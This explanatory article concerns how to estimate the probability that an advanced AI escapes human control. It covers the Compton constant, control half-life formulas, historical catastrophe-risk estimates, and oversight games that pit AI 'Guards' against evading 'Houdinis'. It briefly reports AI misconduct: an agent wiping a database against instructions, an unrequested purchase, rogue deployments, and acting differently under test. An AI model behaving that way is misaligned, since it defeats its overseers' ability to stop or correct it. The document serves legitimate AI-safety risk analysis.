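# Estimating the probability that a highly capable AI system escapes human control

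## What event, and over what period, does the probability refer to?

The probability that an AI system escapes human control is a proposed measure of how dangerous a highly capable system is. Some researchers want developers to calculate it for each powerful system, much as nuclear engineers calculate the probability of a core meltdown. In May 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, demanded that companies trying to build superintelligence do this (The Guardian, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*).

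The systems are mostly AI agents. An agent makes a plan and carries it out over many steps, creating files, acting on websites or handing work to other agents with little or no human attention, whereas a simple chatbot answers a question and stops. Developers keep agents within limits partly through oversight, in which a person or another AI system (the overseer) watches what the agent does and steps in when something looks wrong. They also rely on containment, which means running the agent inside a closed-off computing environment (a "sandbox") that it is not supposed to leave. Either safeguard can fail partly or completely, so "the probability of escape" depends on how much failure counts as an escape.

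*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites two American risk limits for older technologies: a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour for aircraft, and core damage less than once in 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor. Each specifies an event and an exposure, the unit over which the risk accrues. Figures for AI often specify neither. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) argue that even a five percent probability of the worst case should compel governments to act, but they give no period. The figure could mean five percent over the whole future, or five percent a year, which comes to about 40 percent over a decade.

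### From a breached sandbox to permanent loss

The mildest event that people call an escape is a containment failure, in which a system gets out of the environment where its developers meant it to stay. Someone may notice within minutes and switch the system off.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concerns a more serious event, a rogue deployment, in which a set of AI agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR, which tests AI models, grades such deployments by robustness, or how much security and monitoring effort they could withstand. It judged that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in early 2026, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

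An AI system escapes human control when it acts outside its authorised limits and people can no longer reliably stop or correct it. A rogue deployment that a company can find and shut down in an afternoon does not count. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control in nearly the same way, as a state where the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. Their scale of warning levels runs from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, with harm at scale). They also mark a threshold on the scale beyond which nobody can restore the system to a safe state without destructive measures.

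How bad is an escape once it has happened? Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, the "Loss of Control Playbook" of the research group Apollo Research, sort scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how much) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They then proposed three degrees:

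- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to contain. In one of their examples a coding system wiped a live database against explicit instructions; in another, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. The lower boundary is an economic loss of about $1.4 billion, which the authors took from an American national risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
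- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and maximally severe. The other four scenarios fall here, and all four end in human extinction.

This scheme has a weakness for anyone who wants a probability of escape. It uses one number, the estimated economic cost of a scenario, for both severity and persistence, so its graph cannot show a scenario that is high on one and low on the other. Suppose a system copies itself onto computers around the world, does no damage, and resists every attempt to remove it. The economic cost is close to zero, but humans have lost control of that system. A world where people survive but permanently lose any say over AI systems also fits the scheme poorly, because the scheme excludes human disempowerment and ties Strict loss mainly to extinction. An escape probability should be based on persistence, with economic cost, which is also important, reported separately.

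The choice of definition can move the probability from near zero to certainty. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, that includes the wiped database, so loss of control has already happened and its probability is one. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 29 national governments, also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and the database incident falls far short of that condition. Stix and colleagues doubt, probably rightly, that the drafters of the EU code intended the literal reading. Still, two forecasters who expect the same events could give probabilities of 100 percent and 1 percent for loss of control because they define it differently.

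Suppose, with invented figures, that a system has a 1 in 10 chance of a containment failure in a year, that 1 in 20 such failures grows into a rogue deployment, and that people cannot stop 1 in 50 of those deployments. The chance of escape by this route is then 1 in 10,000, a thousand times smaller than the chance of a containment failure. But there are other routes. For example, a system that has wide legitimate access and was never sandboxed could get beyond correction without a containment failure.

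The probability depends on the conditions as well as the event. Stix and colleagues list three conditions outside the model: the deployment context (the job and the setting), the affordances (the tools and openings available) and the permissions (what the system may do with them). Giving the same model access to more of a company's servers therefore changes the probability. The probability of escape through deliberate evasion is the probability that the system makes an attempt multiplied by the probability that an attempt succeeds. A test in which researchers instruct a model to escape measures only the second.

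A usable statement would be something like "the probability that this model, with these tools and under these safeguards, becomes impossible for anyone to stop during one year of use inside the company."

### The Compton constant and p(doom)

Engels, Tegmark and two MIT colleagues gave the name "Compton constant" to the per-system probability that powerful AI will escape human control. They write it *p*c(ASI), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human level at any cognitive work. The name refers to the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have calculated the odds that the first nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere.

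The same paper also defines the constant more narrowly, as the risk of failure in one instance of nested scalable oversight, where a trusted weaker AI system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which, if all goes well, becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. The paper proposes estimating *p* from contests between AI overseers and AI systems instructed to defeat them. (It equates *p* at one point with the overseers' chance of winning, but its later formulas make sense only if *p* is their chance of losing.) Here the probability covers one pass up the whole chain, and the event is a failure at any link. Treating that failure as an escape assumes that nothing outside the chain, such as an engineer cutting the power, would stop the system afterwards.

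The probability that an AI system escapes human control is different from "p(doom)", which is informal shorthand for the probability that advanced AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster. p(doom) covers every system and every route to disaster, and people often give it without a date.

Converting a per-system probability of escape into p(doom) requires several more facts. Suppose developers build 1,000 systems and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of escaping. The chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent, so a tiny risk per system can mean a very large risk for civilisation. p(doom) could be lower than 63 percent because people might contain most of the escapes, though with some harm. It could also be higher because people might use obedient AI systems to cause a disaster in which nothing escapes.

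Writers easily mix up per-system and civilisation-wide probabilities. Engels and colleagues list Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as estimating their per-system *p* at 10 to 20 percent, but don't say whether he had a single system in mind. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) more clearly uses a civilisation-wide probability, since it defines the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI in general. In a worked example it takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that probability is 75 percent over a full-speed "takeoff", a period of very rapid growth in capability. Dividing 75 percent by the number of systems in the world would not give the Compton constant of any of them.

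### Counts, calculations and beliefs

Even with the event and exposure fixed, "one percent" can mean three things, and a different kind of evidence would show it to be wrong under each meaning.

The probability may be a frequency, meaning the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes two studies that estimated such frequencies from tens of thousands of agent runs. The researchers estimated, step by step, how likely an agent was to claim a reward too early in a task that required waiting. This misbehaviour is minor and common, so it is easy to count. According to the paper, the statistical methods would extend to worse outcomes without much difficulty, but the obstacle is that tests seldom record what happened on each attempt. There are no past escapes by superintelligent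 systems to count.

The probability may be a model output, calculated by putting chosen assumptions through equations. The Compton constant will be a number of this kind if anyone calculates it as proposed. Such a number can be badly wrong about the world even when the arithmetic is correct.

The probability may instead be a degree of belief, one person's confidence written as a percentage. Two well-informed people can hold very different degrees of belief without either having miscalculated. Models sometimes use such beliefs as inputs. The 75 percent above began as a worked example and then became the starting point of two papers' equations, whose results are no more reliable than the judgement behind that figure, even when they are given to several decimal places.

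### From one exposure to many years

Companies run AI systems repeatedly, so Engels and colleagues ask what happens if the same risk recurs at a regular interval, *T*. This assumes that a failure on any occasion means permanent loss of control.

The chance of keeping control through one exposure is 1 − *p*. The chance of keeping it through two is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and through *n* it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. In a time *t* there are *t*/*T* exposures, so the probability of still being in control at time *t* is

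P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/T)

The control half-life is the time at which this has fallen to one half. Setting P(t) = 1/2 and taking logarithms gives

half-life = T × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

When *p* is small this is very nearly 0.69 × *T*/*p*.

A 1 percent risk of losing control may be modest for a single month, but if it stays the same every month, the cumulative chance is about 11 percent in the first year and 70 percent within ten. It reaches 50 percent after about 69 months (0.693/0.01005), a little under six years.

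If the risk of losing control is one in a million per day, the half-life is about 693,000 days, or 1,900 years. The half-life is the time it takes for the chance of having lost control to reach 50 percent, which few people would accept, so a long half-life doesn't by itself mean the system is safe. At the same daily risk, the chance reaches 1 percent after about 28 years.

How often a risk is taken can matter more than its probability on each occasion. A one-in-a-million probability per day gives a half-life of 1,900 years, but the same probability per agent run gives a half-life of about 17 hours at a company that starts a million runs a day. Engels and colleagues conclude that the frequency of the risk deserves as much attention as its size. Doubling the interval between exposures doubles the half-life, and when the probability *p* on each occasion is small, halving it has about the same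 effect.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula holds only if *p* stays constant, the exposures are independent, and failure is irreversible. None of these assumptions is reliable for systems that keep improving.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which applies the same mathematics to agents failing at long tasks, notes that under a constant hazard (here, a constant *p*) the half-life is the median time remaining from any starting point. Someone who has kept control for 69 months at a risk of 1 percent a month has a median of another 69 months to go, the same as on the first day. But developers replace their systems with stronger ones every few months, so there is little reason to expect the risk to stay constant. If the risk starts at 0.1 percent a month and stays there, the half-life is about 58 years. If it starts there and doubles every six months,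 the half-life is a little over three years. If safety research instead makes a risk of 1 percent a month halve every six months, the total chance of ever losing control is only about 9 percent, and there is no half-life because the chance never reaches 50 percent.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses a better tool, the hazard rate, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe for a world that has so far avoided one. Summing the hazard over a period gives a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of a catastrophe during that period is 1 − e^(−*H*). The paper divides the hazard into two kinds. State hazard comes from the existence of models at a certain level of capability and accumulates with each month spent at that level. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model, which may behave in ways nobody has seen before, and accumulates with each gain in capability, however long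 the gain takes. Unlike a single *p* per month, this division shows how the pace of development affects risk. Slowing development spreads the same gains over more months, which adds state hazard without changing step hazard. During a pause, state hazard keeps accumulating but step hazard does not.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes in its baseline that development at full speed has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. It also assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally to the total, and that three quarters of the total falls in the last three months of the takeoff. Nobody has measured either hazard. If this distribution over time is roughly right, a company could infer very little about the hazard at the end of the period from a monthly average over the earlier, calmer part.

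Independence fails for a more mundane reason. Thousands of copies of one model share the same weaknesses, and so do the copies of the overseer. An overseer that misses a trick once will probably miss it again. In an invented example, there is an even chance that a system's monthly risk is zero and an even chance that it is 2 percent. The average is 1 percent, and the formula gives a 9 percent chance of still being in control after 20 years. The true figure is about 50 percent, because there is an even chance that the system never fails. After 69 months without a failure, the probability that the system has zero risk rises from 50 to about 80 percent, whereas under the formula the same record would not change the estimated risk. That inference works only if the system behaves the same way throughout, and it has to start again for a more capable successor.

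People can reverse most containment failures and, so far as anyone knows, small rogue deployments. If escapes occur at 1 percent a month and people recover from 99 percent of them, the rate of permanent loss is 0.01 percent a month and the half-life rises from 69 months to nearly 580 years. Any reassuring estimate may therefore depend mostly on the recovery rate, which is likely to fall as systems get better at resisting removal.

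Some losses of control may happen too gradually to date. Stix and colleagues describe loss of control as a "creeping problem", in which it is hard to say when control was lost, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think a gradual loss is more likely than a sudden one. If institutions hand over one decision after another to AI systems until they cannot take the decisions back, there is no single occasion, with its own risk *p*, on which control was lost. The survival formula can't describe that case, and any total that leaves it out covers only sudden escapes.

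### Loss of control as a research priority

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international meeting of researchers, reported that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was. It recommended trying to quantify the probability that each of the most promising control strategies would succeed, which is close to what Engels and colleagues had attempted.

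The successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026), came out in July 2026 with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It has a section on loss-of-control risk assessment, a field it describes as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". The scenarios it covers include systems that actively undermine control, people who passively give it up, and people who deliberately release highly autonomous agents.

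Casper and Mindermann mostly recommend measuring things narrower than escape. They want researchers to assess capabilities that could undermine control, such as evading oversight or acquiring money and computing power, and to assess separately how often and why systems use those capabilities. Recent experiments on self-replication and resistance to shutdown are progress because they measure a specific ability for a particular model, task, environment and budget. Casper and Mindermann treat these results as early evidence about components of escape. In July 2026 they judged that current capabilities were still insufficient for a full loss of control, but warned that some AI systems might soon behave like an invasive species in cyberspace. They also call for red lines precise enough for developers to apply, which requires specifying the event, the system and the conditions.

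## What do earlier calculations of catastrophic odds show?

The scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first US atomic bombs, faced a possible catastrophe that was easy to define. The event was the burning of the whole atmosphere, and the exposure was a single explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945. The Compton constant is named after this episode, but the surviving calculation contains no probability.

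### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The worry was that an atomic bomb might set off nuclear fusion in the air. Light nuclei that collide fast enough can merge and release energy, and the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei do this. If each burning region released enough energy to ignite the next, the reaction would spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who became head of the project's Los Alamos laboratory, was considering the possibility by 1942. Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical division, later recalled that several scientists did the calculations and found the idea "incredibly impossible", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

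Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument in August 1946, a year after the test, as Los Alamos report LA-602. The wartime reasoning was probably similar. LA-602 compares two rates at each temperature: how fast fusing nitrogen releases energy, and how fast hot electrons radiate energy away. Air is so transparent that this radiation escapes instead of keeping the region hot. The fire can spread only if energy is released faster than it is lost.

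Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure, such as that nuclei reacted whenever they touched. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and just above 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. Doing so would have required a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and in a fireball of that size the electrons lose further energy to light through Compton scattering.

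The result was a ratio of energy losses to gains under worst-case assumptions. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. It also acknowledged that some more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself, and it called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Teller had already told the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a detonation under any circumstances. Igniting even an ocean with 20 times the real concentration of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most easily, would take a bomb of 20 million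 megatons.

### Where "three in a million" comes from

The famous number appeared in March 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*. Compton had run the project's Metallurgical Laboratory and had discussed the danger with Oppenheimer. Buck wrote, in a passage reprinted by Inside Science, that Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the earth had been above "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated figures were "slightly less".

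Three in a million was therefore the highest risk Compton would accept. Buck put the calculated probability just below that and gave no separate figure for it.

People who repeated Buck's figure changed it. The Guardian's article on Tegmark, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, gives the odds as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* repeats that version, and neither article mentions a limit. Engels and colleagues write 3 × 10⁻⁵, or three in 100,000, which is ten times Buck's figure and about 90 times the Guardian's.

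Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal, and there are good reasons to doubt part of it. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that LA-602 contains no risk estimate and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had already stated in print in the 1970s that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", after Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited Buck's number in a warning about nuclear explosions.

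Compton seems never to have corrected Buck's account, although it implied a gamble with everyone's life. Kent infers that Compton did make the statement, and that seems right. Most likely, Compton named a risk that felt tolerable in wartime, and no calculation ever produced a probability to compare with it. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to some 7,000 expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number of people who would die).

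### How physicists used the bounds on collider disasters

Physicists published probabilities in 1999, before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State switched on its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. The fear was that a collision might create a "strangelet", a lump of hypothetical "strange matter" that would convert the nuclei it touched into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. The physicist Frank Wilczek called this "not plausible", but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that his remark set off a surge of questions from the press. Wilczek and three colleagues then wrote a safety report for the laboratory. They concluded that theory "firmly excluded" a catastrophe and that observations allowed them to "decisively rule out" a dangerous strangelet.

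The observations concerned cosmic rays, which have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years in collisions like those inside RHIC. If such collisions often made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would be gone, so its survival puts an upper bound on the risk. The panel's bounds for RHIC's planned ten years ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how pessimistic the assumptions were. A second group, at CERN, used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate a main bound of 1 in 50 million.

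Both groups originally suggested that these bounds were enough by themselves to show that the experiment was safe. Kent multiplied the bounds by the world's population, then about 6 billion. The CERN group's main bound allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the panel's weakest allows up to 60,000. Kent thought the government would obviously not have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people, and he argued that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everybody is at least as bad.

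Some of the wording was more reassuring than the bounds justified. In the first version of its report, the panel said that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". It dropped the phrase after Kent's criticism and declined to state what risk would be acceptable. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiment partly on the basis of the first version. The CERN group had written that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but its bound works out at 1 in 500 million per year, which allows a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth over that period.

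Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the population. His objection would be fair if anyone took the 120 deaths as a forecast. A bound is only the largest risk that the evidence cannot exclude, and Kent stresses that the true risk may well be zero. But if someone offers the bound as sufficient reassurance, we should ask whether people would accept a risk of exactly that size. The Moon's survival was also weaker evidence against such a risk than it sounds, because even at the panel's bounds the Moon would have had a 37 percent chance of surviving to the present day.

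CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised a different fear, that it might create tiny black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it in 2008 with three arguments. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, known physics suggests they would keep an electric charge, so any dangerous ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and harmed it long ago. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarf stars that astronomers can still see. Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster, but Mangano put it below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The paper argues that such a small number isn't robust, because the chance that it is wrong is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

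### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned that objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the safety argument is sound. A report that calculates the odds of X really calculates P(X|A), the probability of X given that its own argument holds. The figure a decision-maker needs is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

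The second term is the contribution of argument failure, the possibility that the reasoning behind the estimate is mistaken. Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Readers think there is only a one in a thousand chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if there is one. The first term is 0.999 × 10⁻⁹, and the second is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure, and 99.9 percent of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

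To judge whether one in a thousand is a reasonable rate of serious error, Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers. It estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate should be higher, although the rate may be lower in physics than in medicine. Ord and colleagues also cite research on hospital drug charts, which found that staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though they have every reason to be careful.

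"Probing the Improbable" divides the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed at the level of theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produced heat. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. The paper's example of a model failure is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. Its designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. LA-602, the report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, came from the same laboratory and branch of physics, and the Castle Bravo designers also knew that the stakes were high.

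The argument from exploding stars that RHIC was safe has about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3 percent, far higher than the calculated risk. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence that planets generally survive. They repaired the argument with data on when planets form, and put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

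Admitting uncertainty about an estimate of one in a billion tends to raise it, because almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues make this point in reply to the objection, one of several they consider, that uncertainty could just as easily lower the estimate. The objection would hold for a moderate probability. For the same reason, the correction barely changes a claimed risk of 10 percent, and it lowers an estimate that disaster is nearly certain.

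Another objection is that the extra risk can never go away because no argument is perfect, but it can shrink. If a second argument doesn't share the first one's assumptions, both have to fail before the conclusion loses all support. This is why the three-part case for the LHC's safety is stronger than any of its parts. Independent arguments are hard to find, though. Kent warns that the theoretical and observational arguments about strangelets overlap, because the observations only yield a bound if some of the theory is right.

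Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that dropping one won't end the world. Without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that they were wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in 10 million.

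The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Most mistakes in a safety argument don't make the feared event likely. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the RHIC argument, the new bound on the risk was lower than the old one. The example above put P(X|not A) at one in a thousand. If it is one in a million, the total risk is only two in a billion, and the published figure was nearly right. If it is one in ten, the total is one in 10,000. The formula doesn't supply this value, and Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what it should be for the LHC.

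"Probing the Improbable" works backwards from a tolerable level of risk. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, with 6.5 billion people at risk, the probability that the safety argument is flawed and disaster follows must stay below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality contained a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be under 0.15 percent, and someone would have to explain why it was. Bethe would presumably have replied that the physics explains why, which is convincing for ignition of the atmosphere but much less so for a subject without settled physics.

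Kent took a similar view in an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. In ordinary research, scientists reasonably dismiss a hypothesis with a 1 percent chance of being right. But Kent wrote that even a one in a million chance of error is "alarmingly high" when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe.

### Estimates that experience could check

If a method also predicts smaller, more common accidents, Ord and colleagues suggest checking it against those. People could do something close to this for the space shuttle and nuclear reactors, because they used both repeatedly and kept records.

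The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the breakup of the shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. He reported that working engineers at NASA put the odds of losing a shuttle on a given flight at around 1 in 100, while managers put them at 1 in 100,000. He observed that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one.

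NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights was 39 percent by the engineers' estimate and about one in a million by the managers'. The flights were an unusually clear test of the two estimates, but the test took 30 years, and 14 people died in the two accidents.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400, was far more careful. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. His team combined failure rates for pumps, valves and operators to estimate the probability that a reactor core would melt. The estimate was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with a range of uncertainty.

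In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the study's general method but could not determine whether its probabilities were too high or too low. The group concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". The data were often thin, some of the statistics were questionable, and nobody knew how to estimate the probability of a single fault disabling several safeguards at once. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

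One accident can't show that 1 in 20,000 was wrong, but it does show how the study was useful. A small leak and operator mistakes caused the accident, and the study had drawn attention to both kinds of failure at a time when regulators worried mainly about large pipes breaking. Rasmussen's team knew more about which failures mattered than about how often they would happen, and a company estimating the odds of an AI escape could easily end up in the same position.

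### What Tegmark asked AI companies to do

Tegmark based his May 2025 demand on the comparison with Trinity. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told the Guardian. He argued that if several companies calculated the Compton constant and agreed on it, the consensus would create the political will for global safety rules. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports that Tegmark had done similar calculations himself and found a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

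One advantage of a published percentage over a good feeling is that outsiders can challenge it. Kent could show what was wrong with the collider bounds only because physicists had written down the bounds and their assumptions. If companies all used the same method, their agreement would add less than Tegmark hopes, because a single mistake could affect all their estimates.

The larger difficulty is that AI researchers lack advantages the physicists had. The physicists knew the mechanism they feared, nitrogen fusion, and could write down the energy balance it had to satisfy, with established laws governing both sides. Where a quantity was unknown, they could substitute the largest value physics allowed and check that the answer still held. They also didn't have to worry that air would behave differently when tested, as an AI system might.

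An AI system might escape by many routes, including some that nobody has thought of, and no law limits how persuasive or resourceful a more capable system can be. It may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. The closest equivalent to LA-602 would be to show that humans could still correct a system even if it tried as hard as it could to prevent them, assuming the value least favorable to the developer for every uncertain quantity. Researchers can attempt this for a weak system in a closed environment, but nobody knows what the worst case is for a superintelligent one.

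*Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 paper on risk assessment, argues for estimating the probability anyway. The *Challenger* engineers also had no large statistical trials to support their warnings, and the paper treats the difference between their evidence and the evidence about AI as one of degree. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to produce a number, but it will include a far larger allowance for a flawed argument than any estimate in physics. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company calculates a one in a million chance of escape, that its argument has a 10 percent chance of being unsound, and that the chance of escape in that case is 1 percent. The overall probability is then about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

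## Can the probability be calculated from contests between AI systems and their overseers?

Researchers can count how often a strong language model gets something past a weaker one, although they can't observe a superintelligent system trying to escape. Engels and colleagues based their method on such counts. They had language models play four oversight games, fitted lines to the scores, and used those lines to calculate how well oversight would work when the overseer is far less capable than its opponent. The paper came out in April 2025, and they presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

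Like LA-602, the Los Alamos report on igniting the atmosphere, the method compares two rival quantities, in this case skill at overseeing and skill at evading oversight, to see which grows faster as AI systems become more capable. Engels and colleagues had only the chatbots' scores to work from, not established laws.

### Turning game results into probabilities

Each game has an overseer (the "Guard") and an opponent (the "Houdini"). Both have an Elo rating, the kind of rating chess players have, and the difference between the two gives the overseer's chance of winning:

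P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

G is the overseer's rating at this game and H is the opponent's. If the ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time. It wins 76 percent of the time with a 200-point advantage and 91 percent with a 400-point advantage. An overseer 400 points behind wins 9 percent of the time.

These ratings cover only models that have played the game. To predict how a stronger model would do, Engels and colleagues connect skill at the game to general ability. They measure general ability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. For each game, they draw one graph for skill at overseeing and one for skill at evading, with general ability along the bottom.

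Engels and colleagues assume that each graph starts flat, rises in a straight line and then goes flat again. On the first flat stretch, a model is too weak to play the game properly, and a little more ability doesn't help. By the second, it has mastered the game. A simple counting game has both flat stretches. Two players start with 21 tokens and take turns removing between one and four, and whoever takes the last token wins. A model that can't follow the rules will lose. A model that knows to always leave a multiple of five plays perfectly, so a cleverer model can do no better. Engels and colleagues validated their framework on a modified version of Nim, a game of the same family, before applying it to oversight.

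The calculation depends mostly on the sloping middle part, where the slope is the number of points of game skill that come with each extra point of general ability. Once researchers know the slope and height of both lines, they can calculate the odds for any overseer against any opponent, including ones that don't exist yet.

### Chains of overseers

A direct contest between a weak trusted system and a superintelligent one would probably go badly. Nested oversight splits it into smaller contests, in which each system that passes becomes the overseer of the next. The paper describes the whole climb with two gaps. The general gap, A, is how much more capable the final system is than the first overseer. The domain gap, D, is how much better the final system is at evading than the first overseer is at catching. If both lines have a slope of 1 and the chain has *n* equal steps, then

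P(chain succeeds) = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − A + A/n)/400))^n

The expression D − A + A/n is the opponent's advantage at each step. The exponent is *n* because every overseer in the chain has to win.

Suppose the general gap is 400 and the domain gap is 0. The final system is much more capable overall, but it is only as good at evading as the first overseer is at catching, so the overseer wins a direct contest 50 percent of the time.

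With two steps, the overseer first faces a system halfway up, 200 points less capable than the final one. Because the slope is 1, that system is also 200 points worse at evading, so the overseer wins 76 percent of the time. The halfway system then oversees the final one. It is 200 points better at catching than the first overseer, so it also wins 76 percent of the time. The chance that both succeed is about 0.76 × 0.76, or 57.7 percent.

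| Steps | Overseer's advantage at each step | Chance of winning each step | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 267 points | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 300 points | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 360 points | 88.8% | 30.6% |

Each extra step makes the individual contests easier for the overseer but adds another contest that the overseer can lose. Two steps work best in this case, and the chain still fails about 42 percent of the time.

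The example also favors the overseers, because a domain gap of 0 across a general gap of 400 gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. If the two were evenly matched at equal general ability, the domain gap would also be 400. One step would then succeed 9 percent of the time and two steps only 6 percent, so nesting would reduce the chance of success. Across their simulations, Engels and colleagues likewise found that a single step is best when opponents have the advantage at equal ability.

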